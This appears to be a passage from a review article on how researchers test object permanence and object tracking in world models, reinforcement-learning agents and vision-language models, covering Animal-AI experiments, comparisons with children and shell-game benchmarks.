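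LeWorldModel and Fork-JEPA reduce each frame to a single list of numbers, so researchers cannot divide the models' errors by patch in this way. The Fork-JEPA test partly compensates for this by using matched events that share the same starting frames and actions. The model's errors at the moment of the event must therefore come from the altered frame, though not necessarily from anything the model represents as an object.

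Another difficulty is that an event may look impossible when it isn't. *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scene in which two cubes fall behind a wall and the wall then rises to show three. If the wall was there from the start, a third cube may already have been behind it. The three cubes should surprise the model only if it first saw that the space was empty. A model that carries forward only what it has seen would be surprised either way, so Dai and colleagues built one that revises its estimate of what was hidden once it sees the outcome.

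### Objects that go out of sight

Teleports in plain view don't test object permanence, which requires a model to represent something it cannot currently see. Early systems that passed tests of object permanence had help identifying objects. PLATO, a 2022 model, learned physical expectations from video, but its designers supplied a mask marking each object in the scene. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, by Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), describes a system that finds the objects itself. The system keeps a separate slot, a set of numbers, for each object and can update a slot from its own predictions when the object is out of sight.

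Traub and colleagues showed the system scenes in which two objects passed behind a screen and only one came out. The error in the missing object's slot rose when the object should have reappeared (p = 0.047), and rose more clearly when the screen fell over and revealed nothing (p < 0.001). Until the screen fell, the system tended to represent the object as still behind it. The test used only 11 impossible videos of simple shapes, and the analysis excluded slots that had lost track of their object.

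Newer models learn from far more varied video, usually without slots. Xu and Cai report that earlier work found V-JEPA models trained on large collections of natural video to be sensitive to several kinds of physical violation. They also report that V-JEPA models have done less well on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with complex scenes and moving cameras. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) report nearly perfect scores on short physical interactions between a hand and objects, but their benchmark omits object permanence because it requires memory over several frames.

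Researchers can also have a video model continue an event, instead of measuring its error on a finished clip. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 video models the first half of an animated scene and had them generate the second. Their 150 types of scene include balls rolling through a tunnel, screens passing in front of objects, and things hidden in moving containers. Twenty people then compared pairs of results without knowing which model had made them.

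Some of the errors show that the models had lost track of how many objects were hidden or where they were. In one scene, three coloured balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 showed four coming out. In another, a ball lay under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable, which then rotated by 180 degrees. Seedance 2.5 animated the rotation correctly but lifted the cup that was now at the front, as if the ball had stayed in its old place. Zhang and colleagues' own model lifted the cup with the ball, which was now at the back.

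Zhang and colleagues had trained that model on 1.5 million animations made with the same 150 scene generators, which varied the colours, materials and lighting so that the model could not rely on surface features. Counting each tie as half a win, it won 73.1% of its comparisons, against 77.9% for each of the two leaders and 44.2% for the next-best model that continues a video from its last frame. It ranked first on scenes where a screen passes in front of stationary objects, and third on the other two types of permanence scene. This suggests that training on varied examples can improve performance on permanence scenes, although the models differ in other ways and they did not include the same model without the extra training.

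The rankings don't show how often any model gets object permanence right. Judges also considered how natural the motion looked and how well the clip matched the text prompt, and each model was in only about 50 comparisons. Half of the models edit the frames they receive, which makes it hard for them to show anything that happens after those frames, so their low rankings may be weak evidence of whether they represent hidden objects.

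### From expectations to goals

Surprise shows what a predictor expects, but the policy may rely on different information. A world model could track a coin perfectly while the policy in the same game just runs to the right. Even parts of one network can diverge, as the CoinRun agent's value estimate and policy did at the end wall.

LeWorldModel has a closer connection between the two, although it has no learned goal. The user gives it a picture of the desired outcome, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to that picture:

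```
cost of a plan = ‖z_predicted result − z_goal picture‖²
```

This is the same distance that measures surprise. If changing the colour of an object has no effect on z, it cannot affect the plan. If it does affect z, the plan may or may not change. Suppose that z consists of two numbers, that two plans would lead to (3, 0) and (5, 0), and that the goal picture gives (3.5, 0). The costs are 0.25 and 2.25, so the planner picks the first plan. Now someone recolours the object in the goal picture:

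| Goal picture | z | Cost of first plan | Cost of second plan | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.5, 0) | 0.25 | 2.25 | first |
| Recoloured, colour stored separately | (3.5, 4) | 16.25 | 18.25 | first |
| Recoloured, colour mixed with position | (5.5, 4) | 22.25 | 16.25 | second |

The squared change in z is 16 in the second row and 20 in the third, so the two recolourings would look about equally surprising, but only one changes what the planner does. Maes and colleagues take the goal picture from later in the same recording, where the object has its usual colour, so their planning results don't show which row describes LeWorldModel.

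The measured results also suggest that surprise is a poor guide to behaviour. LeWorldModel reached its goal in 86% of Wu and colleagues' TwoRoom trials, where teleports were only 1.3 times as surprising as colour changes. In Cube, the ratio was 1.9, but the model succeeded in only 66% of trials. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this doesn't rule out a connection, but a planner can evidently do well even when teleports are not much more surprising than colour changes.

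### Testing the value estimate

When an agent is trained by reward, its value estimate is more closely tied to its goal than a next-frame prediction is, because the estimate responds only to things the network associates with future reward. An experimenter could therefore make the same changes to the rewarded object and record the value estimate instead of the prediction error.

Take a trained agent whose reward is a yellow coin, stop all further learning, and choose a moment when the coin is in view and within reach. Then make edited copies of that observation. In one the coin is blue, in another a yellow gem replaces it, and in a third there is nothing there. For each edit, compute how much of the coin's contribution to the value estimate V survives:

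```
share kept = (V_edited − V_empty) / (V_original − V_empty)
```

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| What the agent sees | Value estimate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow coin | 8 | 1 |
| Blue coin | 3 | 0.17 |
| Yellow gem | 7 | 0.83 |
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |

This value estimate would depend mainly on colour. If the original coin adds almost nothing to V, the share is meaningless, but the result still shows that the estimate does not depend on the coin. The test also needs a control like the box that stood out of the screen's path. A network may give odd values to any unfamiliar image, so the experimenter should recolour an unrewarded object by the same amount and check that V hardly changes.

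An experimenter can test for object permanence by giving an agent with memory two histories that end in the same image. In one, the coin slides behind a screen. In the other, the coin disappears in plain view, and then the screen moves into place. If the agent represents the hidden coin, V should be higher after the first history.

The standard learning signal in reinforcement learning already provides a measure of surprise for this test. It compares the value before a step, V(s), with the reward r plus the discounted value after it:

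```
δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)
```

If the coin vanishes in plain view, V falls from 8 to 2. With γ = 0.99 and no reward, δ is 1.98 − 8 = −6.02. If the coin slides behind the screen and V stays at 8, δ is only −0.08. In that case, the large drop should come when the screen lifts and reveals no coin.

No published experiment seems to make all of these comparisons on one agent, but researchers have made some of them. Langosco and colleagues compared CoinRun images with and without the coin. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, went further with an agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward the first time it collects a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers edited the game state to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, and recorded the value estimate for all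 four combinations.

The state with both had the highest value in 95.61% of cases, against 25% if the order were random, so the value estimate depended on more than the diamond. The estimate was also higher for a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, than for an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. In the coin test, V may therefore fall if an edit makes the object look unusable or out of reach, even though the agent still recognises the object.

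Naderi and colleagues' agent receives codes for the things around it rather than an image. A diamond has one code and a plant another, so the experimenters cannot change a diamond's colour while leaving it a diamond. The agent also has no memory, which rules out the test with the screen.

*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) describes a design much closer to that test, for an agent that searches for hidden objects. Once the agent has found the object, the experimenters turn the agent to one side, remove the object, and let the agent take four more actions. They then replay the episode with the same actions but the object invisible throughout, and compare the agent's internal states at the end of the two runs. The agent sees the same thing during the last four actions of both runs, so any consistent difference must come from having seen the object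 earlier. The comparison covers the agent's internal representations but not its value estimate.

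## Searching for a reward that is out of sight

An agent's internal states may record where a hidden object is without affecting its behaviour. A direct test is to hide the reward and see where the agent goes. If the agent's goal is attached to a visible feature, such as the colour green, it has nothing to follow once the only green ball rolls behind a wall. It may still find the ball by wandering, but it shouldn't choose the correct wall more often than chance. Newly hatched chicks do better than chance when their imprinting object disappears behind a screen.

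### The memory a search needs

Suppose a ball drops behind one of three identical walls. Once it is out of sight, the agent's view is the same whichever wall hides it. If the ball is equally likely to be behind each wall, a policy without memory can't pick the right one more than a third of the time. To do better, the agent has to remember the wall until it chooses. This takes less than two bits of memory, and 12 hiding places would take less than four.

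An agent can sometimes find the ball without internal memory. If it turns towards the falling ball, it is left facing where the ball went, and a memoryless policy only has to walk forwards. Experimenters can prevent this by holding the agent still until the ball has disappeared.

A longer search takes more memory. In one task in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026), an agent searches a house for an object that could be in any of several places, and has to remember which ones it has checked. With 12 equally likely places, an agent that never repeats a check needs 6.5 checks on average, while one that picks a place at random each time needs 12. *Align While Search* (2025) treats this kind of memory as a changing belief about where the object is. If the object is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, finding the first one empty raises the probability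 for each of the others from 1/4 to 1/3.

### Cups, holes and a blackout

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory for running animal experiments on artificial agents. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a square arena 40 times as wide as the agent. The agent sees only what is in front of it, and at each step it can move, turn by six degrees, do both or do nothing. Green and yellow balls give a reward, and touching a red "death zone" subtracts a point and ends the episode. Experimenters can freeze the agent while it watches something happen, or black out its view.

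Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, presented a battery of object-permanence tests for this arena. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, selected three types of task from it:

- **Three cups:** a ball falls into one of three walled areas. The agent climbs a ramp to enter one and can't get out again, so it has only one choice.
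- **Grid:** from the top of a large ramp, the agent watches a ball fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. It then has to drop into the right hole.
- **Chick task:** a ball rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and disappears behind a wall, as in Chiandetti and Vallortigara's work with chicks.

Each type also has control tasks with a similar layout where the ball stays visible, for example because the walls are transparent or the holes are shallow.

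An agent could pass the cup and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the ball and searching from there, without representing the ball as still existing. Some of the chick tasks rule out this strategy with a blackout. The agent's view goes dark while the ball is equally far from both sides, and by the time the view returns, the ball is out of sight. The place where the agent last saw the ball is now empty, so the agent has to work out where the ball went from the direction it was rolling, or from the fact that only one wall could hide it.

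An agent could solve many of the chick tasks by going behind the largest wall. This wouldn't help with the cups, whose walls are equally wide, or with the grid, which has no walls. But an agent that first went to where it last saw the ball, then tried the largest wall, might pass most tasks of all three types.

The hiding places also stay still, so an agent only has to remember the right place. In some of the animations Zhang and colleagues used to test video models, the container moves after the object enters it. A similar task in the arena could distinguish a goal attached to the ball from one attached to the place where the ball disappeared.

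### Ten trained agents and 30 children

For the 2024 experiment, Voudouris and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms. PPO adjusts a policy directly by trial and error. Dreamer-v3 also learns a world model. They trained one agent with each algorithm on each of five curricula:

| Agent number | Training tasks | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic tasks, such as going round an obstacle to reach a ball | 2 million |
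| 2 | Basic tasks and 300 control tasks | 4 million |
| 3 | Basic tasks and all control tasks | 8 million |
| 4 | Basic tasks, 300 control tasks and 300 hidden-ball tasks | 6 million |
| 5 | Basic tasks, all control tasks and 300 hidden-ball tasks | 10 million |

They compared these ten agents with randomly acting agents and with one that followed hand-written rules. The rule-following agent approached any ball it saw, avoided red zones and steered round walls. It had no memory of balls it had seen, so its performance shows how well an agent can do when its goal is attached to something it can currently see.

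Thirty children aged four to seven played the same game with a hand-held controller, helping a farmer collect apples. They attempted 38 hidden-ball tasks after a tutorial of basic and control tasks. The artificial agents attempted 4,202 tasks, 1,830 of them with a hidden ball.

Overall, the children passed 73.63% of their tasks, the rule-following agent 42.79% and the best Dreamer agent 20.16%. The best PPO agent passed 9.42%, barely more than the random agents' 8.91%. These are the percentages passed for each type of task:

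| Agent | Basic | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Rule-following | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 2 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
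| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| PPO 2 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO 3 | 37.4 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| PPO 4 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PPO 5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Random | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

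The overall figures are based on different mixtures of tasks, since the ball was hidden in about three quarters of the children's tasks but only 44% of the agents'. Weighting the three types of hidden-ball task as they were for the children gives pass rates of about 66% for the children, 27% for the rule-following agent, 15% for Dreamer 4 and 12% for Dreamer 3.

### What the failures show

The cup results provide little evidence about whether the trained agents have object permanence, because none of the ten did better than the random agents even when the ball was visible. Whatever stopped them from reaching a visible ball, perhaps the ramps, could also have stopped them from reaching a hidden one.

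In the grid tasks, Dreamer 3 passed 70.4% with the ball in view, about as many as the children, but only 5.7% with the ball hidden. If every hidden grid had 12 holes, an agent that navigated as well as Dreamer 3 did with the ball in view, but chose a hole at random, would pass about 5.9% (70.4 / 12). With fewer holes, it would pass more. Dreamer 3's score on the hidden tasks is therefore no evidence that it used what it had seen, even though it scored slightly higher than the random agents, which navigate badly.

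The rule-following agent's score fell similarly, from 58.0% to 3.9%. So Dreamer 3 behaved as if its goal attached to a visible ball. But its training included none of the hidden-ball tasks, so it may never have needed to remember where a ball had gone. The result doesn't show that the algorithm couldn't learn to do so with suitable training.

Agents 4 and 5 did train on hidden balls. Dreamer 4 passed about a quarter of the chick tasks whether the ball was visible or hidden. This is weak evidence of permanence, since the rule-following agent passed almost half of the hidden version with no memory. It probably did so by sometimes coming across the ball while going round a wall. Voudouris and colleagues therefore counted success as robust evidence of permanence only if an agent beat both the random agents and the rule-following one.

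Extra training also seems to have damaged basic skills. Dreamer 1 passed 80.5% of the basic tasks, but Dreamer 2, which had also trained on control tasks, passed only 9.4%. Judging by the step counts, the agents seem to have trained on one group of tasks at a time, in blocks of two million steps, so later training may have overwritten earlier learning. Dreamer 5 trained the longest, including on tasks with hidden balls, but it failed almost everything, so we can't tell from its failures whether it lacked object permanence.

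It is also unclear whether the PPO agents could have passed, because Voudouris and colleagues don't say whether the agents had any memory. Without memory, even a perfect navigator would have had to guess in the cup and grid tasks.

One of the children's results is also odd, because they did better with hidden cups than with visible ones. But the difference wasn't significant, and the visible-cup score comes from a single tutorial task, when they were still learning the controls. Hiding the ball made almost no difference to their performance on the grid and chick tasks. We would expect this if their goal remained attached to the ball, although remembering its location would have been enough in most of these tasks.

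Longer training didn't solve the problem in *The Animal-AI Environment*. Its tests include a different set of 900 tasks in ten levels, one of which covers object permanence and working memory. After 25 million steps, Dreamer-v3 beat the random agents on four levels, but not on that one. PPO did little better than chance on most levels. The permanence level was also hard for two winning entries from an earlier competition and for children aged six to ten, so a low score there is weaker evidence of a missing ability than a low score on the grid.

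### Separating imitation from clumsiness

An agent with object permanence may fail because it can't climb a ramp, while one without it may pass by going to where it last saw the ball. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, tried to distinguish such agents by estimating several abilities at once. Their method describes each task by its demands, such as how long the ball is hidden, how many hiding places there are, and whether there is a ramp. It then looks for the abilities that best explain which tasks an agent passes. In a slightly simplified form, the model is:

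```
P(pass) = (1 − n) × permanence × navigation × vision + n × ν
```

Each of the three factors lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying them means that good eyesight, for example, can't make up for an inability to reach the ball. The noise level n covers unreliable behaviour, and ν is a fixed pass rate for that noise. The permanence factor is 1 if nothing hides the ball. Otherwise it is:

```
permanence = σ(memory − time hidden) × σ(OP − time hidden × number of places)
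where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

OP is the estimated object-permanence ability. For an agent with a memory score of 4 seconds, the first term is 0.88 when the ball has been hidden for 2 seconds and 0.5 when it has been hidden for 4.

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a model can find the reason for a failure. One agent has permanence but climbs badly. It passes 10% of tasks with a ramp and 90% of tasks without one. Another climbs well but lacks permanence. It passes 90% of tasks with a visible ball and a third of those with a hidden one. An experimenter who doesn't know which agent this is observes three results:

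| Result | Probability for the poor climber | Probability for the agent without permanence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with a hidden ball and a ramp | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| Fails with a visible ball and a ramp | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Passes with a hidden ball and no ramp | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.7 |

The first failure barely distinguishes the two. If both were equally likely at the start, the three results together favour the poor climber by about 33 to 1.

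To test the method, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One simulated the results of 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer those strengths and weaknesses from the results alone. The second team described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases. It was especially good at recognising agents that had object permanence but failed for another reason, such as difficulty with lava or small balls.

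The method failed to identify two simulated imitators, which always went to where they had last seen the ball. They passed 99% and 94% of the tasks, and the model's estimates of their permanence were nearly the highest possible. Their strategy mainly failed in the chick tasks, where it led them into lava, but only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks with a hidden ball. Burden and colleagues suggest giving these tasks much more weight when an agent does well on the others. An imitator should fail consistently when the blackout makes the last-seen place useless, while an agent that has permanence but climbs badly should fail wherever there is a ramp, even when the ball is visible.

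The estimates also depend on which demands the model includes. One simulated agent usually failed when the object hiding the ball was bright green. The model had no term for colour, so it attributed some of these failures to lava. Another agent had a poor memory, which the model partly attributed to weak object permanence.

Burden and colleagues applied this version of the method only to simulated agents. It would probably leave us uncertain whether most of the PPO and Dreamer agents have object permanence, because they failed so many tasks with the ball in view.

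### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models in Animal-AI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received an image, wrote a short script to move or turn the agent, then received another image. Earlier images and scripts from the same episode stayed in its input, so it had a record of what it had seen. The prompt specified which balls to collect, so the models didn't have to learn the goal from reward.

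The models attempted four tasks from each of the ten levels, three times each. They managed some of the easiest levels but succeeded only sporadically on the permanence level. They scored about as low there as the best competition agents, and with scores that low, a real difference might not show. Children aged six to ten did clearly better on that level. Mecattaf and colleagues also tried showing the models a worked solution to a simple task, but only on the first three levels, where it made no notable overall difference.

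These failures are also ambiguous. The models saw nothing while a script was running, so they could miss the moment a ball disappeared. They often lined up almost correctly with a ball but walked past it, and they could write at most 30 scripts per episode. Twelve attempts per model on the permanence level are too few to tell whether memory, vision or steering caused the failures.

No one seems to have published object-permanence results from Animal-AI for the much stronger models of 2026. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* found earlier frontier models near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. Bugaud (2026) compared language models with rodents on tasks drawn as text. Open-weight models scored well below the approximate rodent level and had particular trouble with navigation and with keeping track of what had happened during a trial.

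A text map removes much of the visual difficulty, so even a high score on such tasks wouldn't show that a model could watch a ball roll behind a wall and then fetch it. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, argue that benchmarks can detect separate object skills but not whether a system can use them together. They also warn that designers may do the hard part for the system by supplying the output of one skill. In *Align While Search*, for example, a separate module tracks where the object might be, so a successful search wouldn't show that the language model could do this alone.

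For future tests, Mecattaf and colleagues suggest letting a model control the agent frame by frame, or first training it on simple navigation. They also propose using the larger set of permanence tasks, which includes the visible controls and the blackout.

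## Following one object among look-alikes

In most of the Animal-AI tasks, an agent can find the hidden ball by going to where it disappeared. That strategy fails in a shell game, where someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups around, and the agent has to pick the cup that covers the ball. If the cups look alike, the game tests whether the agent can keep track of one particular cup.

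### Why the cups should be identical

If the ball is under the only red cup, an observer can ignore the swaps and look for red at the end. If the cups are identical, the last frame looks the same whichever cup has the ball, so the observer can find it only by tracking how the cups moved. Infants can similarly use paths alone to tell whether they have seen one duck or two.

The video has to show enough of that history. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, require that between consecutive frames, each cup moves less than half the smallest distance between any two cups. Suppose the cups are always at least 20 cm apart and move at most 9 cm between frames. The cup within 9 cm of a cup's old position must then be the same cup, because every other cup is at least 11 cm away. If two cups swap places completely between two frames, those frames look identical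 and no observer could detect the swap.

The cups also have to move after they hide the ball. In a task from *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), a ball is visible for five steps before three identical mugs cover the possible positions, and the robot then has to touch, push or lift the right mug. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) includes a similar task in which the cups stay still after hiding the ball. A robot can solve both tasks by remembering where the ball was, so training on such tasks can't favour a goal about the cup over a goal about its place.

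### Two cups and three cups

With two cups, every swap moves the ball to the other side. The observer only has to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even, because the ball is back where it started after every even number of swaps.

With three cups, the order of the swaps matters too. The letters here are for the reader's benefit, since the cups look the same:

| Swap | Cups from left to right | Ball, under cup A |
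|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C | left |
| Left and middle | B A C | middle |
| Middle and right | B C A | right |
| Left and middle | C B A | right |

If the middle-and-right swap came before the two left-and-middle swaps, the ball would end up on the left, so counting each kind of swap is not enough. The simplest method is to remember where the ball is and update that after every swap. An observer who misses the second swap in the table will wrongly conclude that the ball is on the left.

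### Giveaways in earlier videos

The Perception Test, an older video benchmark, includes 189 clips of cup games. Gemini 3 Pro answered 80% correctly. Liu and Lee found that in many clips the cups looked different from one another or were transparent, and that at least two clips continued until someone lifted the cups. On the 107 clips without such clues, the model's accuracy was 36%. On the 65 of those with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it was 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

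Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench, a set of 100 computer-generated videos, half with cups and half with face-down playing cards. Each video has three objects and five two-second swaps. Once the shuffling starts, no single frame shows which object is the target or which two are changing places. All the existing models they tested scored near chance. Most could say where the ball was if there were no swaps, but accuracy fell sharply after just one.

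The models also did no better than chance with two cups. This alone doesn't show that they missed everything. If an observer misses each of n swaps with probability m, and otherwise counts correctly, the chance of a correct answer is:

```
P(correct) = (1 + (1 − 2m)^n) / 2
```

An observer who misses one swap in five would be right only 54% of the time after five swaps. The sharp fall after a single swap is therefore better evidence of a serious problem with perceiving the movement than low accuracy after five. Gemini 3's written reasoning also suggests this problem. It followed the ball logically through the swaps it listed, but it often misidentified the moving cups or invented swaps.

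The best models have since improved greatly. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the VET-Bench cup games and 96% of the card games, and that GPT-6.1 solved every game of both kinds. GPT-6.1 also solved 92.5% of the 107 real clips and 91.3% of their mirrored versions, so it had probably not memorised the answers. Open-weight models from eight families still scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench.

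### Seeing the swaps and combining them

A model can fail a shell game because it misperceives the swaps or because it cannot combine them. To separate these causes, *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) tells a model in words where the ball starts, then gives it ten swaps, either in words or as images that each show which two cups change places.

Six models identified the swap in a single image perfectly. But when GPT-4o reasoned step by step about a whole game, it found the ball in only 36.6% of the image games, compared with 98.2% of the text games. Its accuracy on the image games rose to 98.2% when it translated each image into words before reasoning.

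Even when the task was given in text, models scored near chance if they answered immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.4% this way and 100% when it wrote out its steps, a difference that vision cannot explain. Later reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also did well with images. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and GPT-5.2 scored 99%.

In video, a model must also recognise swaps from movement. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the ball in every ten-swap image game but was near chance on VET-Bench, so its main difficulty there was probably perceiving the swaps.

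### The argument from serial computation

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that models struggle to combine swaps because each swap has to act on the result of the last one. Most vision-language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In an attention layer, the network's record of one frame can draw on its records of earlier frames, but a result computed in that layer is available to later frames only in the next layer. If the network updates the ball's position one swap at a time, it will run out of layers in a long enough game. Writing out the steps avoids this because each written position becomes an input for the next step.

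Liu and Lee prove that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can decide without intermediate steps whether five or more identical objects have all returned to their starting places, for videos of every length. The proof doesn't cover three cups, for which shortcuts may exist, or rule out success at a particular length. For example, a network could get through 50 swaps in six rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. The failures on three-cup games may therefore reflect what networks learn in training more than what they could compute.

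Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with eight attention layers, on shell games and then looked for the problem inside it. They used probes to find the first layer from which they could read the ball's position. That layer was about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps there were no layers left.

Their recurrent version of the model changes what later frames can draw on. Once a group of frames has passed through an attention layer, later groups read that layer's output for it instead of its input. If x is what enters the layer for a group of frames and z is what leaves it, the change is roughly this:

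```
ordinary layer:    z_t = f(x_1, ..., x_t)
recurrent layer:   z_t = f(x_t, z_1, ..., z_(t−1))
```

The same layer can now compute the ball's new position from its last one, no matter how long the game is. Ye and colleagues trained the ordinary and recurrent versions on the same data, with at most eight swaps in the videos and 30 in the image games. They trained both to output the ball's position after every group of frames.

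This table gives the percentage of games each model solved. "Direct" means that the model answered without reasoning first:

| Model | Cup video, 5 swaps | Card video, 5 swaps | Images, 10 swaps | Cup video, 16 swaps | Images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 32 | 38 | 36.4 | 42 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 96 | 100 | 97.6 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct | 30 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
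| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | 84 | 92 | 99 | 78 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the games | 100 | 100 | 91.6 | 37 | 38 |
| Recurrent version, trained on the games | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

The recurrent model answered directly and still solved 84% of image games with 100 swaps. The two frontier models needed hundreds of words of reasoning per video. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the short games but fell to about chance on the long ones. GPT-6 Sol did better with 50 swap images than with 16 swaps on video, which suggests that perceiving the movement was harder for it than combining the swaps.

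To check that the recurrent model used its stored state, Ye and colleagues copied the state from one game into another halfway through. This switched 98% of the model's later answers to those of the game the state came from. They also ran the ordinary model twice on each input, which adds depth but carries nothing forward from frame to frame. This version solved only 31% of the 16-swap videos and 42% of the 50-swap image games.

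Recurrence alone was not enough, since a recurrent model that didn't have to name the ball's position during training stayed at chance. On the Perception Test as a whole, the recurrent model also scored 1.8 points lower than the ordinary one after similar training. It was better at reporting the state of things after an action but worse at recalling the order of events.

### Do the models lack core knowledge?

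In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) offer a broader explanation for such failures, arguing that the models lack the kind of core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. They tested 230 models on their benchmark, CoreCognition, which has 1,503 questions about 12 abilities.

The models tended to do worse on abilities that appear early in childhood than on later ones such as tool use. On object permanence, people scored 88%, GPT-4o 53% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 57%. Larger models improved less on most of the early abilities than on the later ones, and reasoning models had no significant advantage on ten of the 12 abilities. Li and colleagues also altered 45 items to reverse the correct answer. Some models did well on the originals but scored below chance on the altered versions, as though they had relied on familiar patterns.

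Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, consider three possible causes. Models may lack built-in faculties they need, or they may have the knowledge in a form too scattered to retrieve. The third possibility is that training mixes simple and advanced material from the start, whereas children learn the simple things first. Luo and colleagues conclude that none of these makes core knowledge unattainable for current architectures, and they propose training models on large numbers of simulated psychology experiments.

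The evidence suggests that models fail long shell games mainly because they can't do enough serial computation. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of their model in the same way, and only the recurrent one coped with long games. It is not clear that more examples of hidden objects would have helped the other version. Models that failed the text games when answering directly succeeded once they wrote out the steps, which also suggests that a missing concept of objects was not their main problem.

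CoreCognition's permanence score is hard to interpret for a similar reason. One of the scenarios behind its questions is a game with shuffled cups. A model could represent the ball as still existing but get the question wrong because it lost track of which cup held it. Most of Liu and Lee's models could locate the ball when nobody moved the cups, although they could have done this by remembering the opening frames.

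A limit on serial computation doesn't explain why models failed after one swap, since tracking one swap requires only one update. Those failures fit the claim about core knowledge better, because a model that doesn't connect a cup's successive positions into one path is missing something close to Spelke's principle of continuity. But a simpler weakness in perceiving motion could also explain them, and the results so far don't distinguish between the two.

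Success at a shell game may also depend on a narrow skill. Liu and Lee trained Molmo2, an open model that can already track objects, to write out the target's path before answering. Yang and colleagues report that the trained model solved 92% of the VET-Bench cup games but only 33% of the real clips. Cohen and Mooney used reinforcement learning to train a small model on image swaps. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 90% on that task, but only from 38% to 39% on the same game in text. Infants, by contrast, apply their expectations about objects to ducks, dolls and balls without separate training on each.

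### Acting on the right individual

Suppose a robot has to lift the cup with the ball under it but has lost track of which of three cups it is. If it may keep looking, it can lift the cups one by one until it finds the ball, which identifies the right cup. If the task instead concerns one of three identical sealed test tubes with the same contents, inspecting them later can't show which is the right one. The robot needs a label or an unbroken record of the tube's movements, and without either it should ask or stop.

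Yang and colleagues' method, Track, Then Bind, keeps such a record outside the model. It numbers the cups and follows them with a separate tracking program. It asks the vision-language model which numbered cup the ball is under just after the ball disappears, then uses the tracker's record to find where that cup ends up. With this method, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 28% to 100% on both VET-Bench games and from 34% to 51% on the real clips. The model scored only 33% to 44% when it was shown the numbered cups but asked where the ball was at the end.

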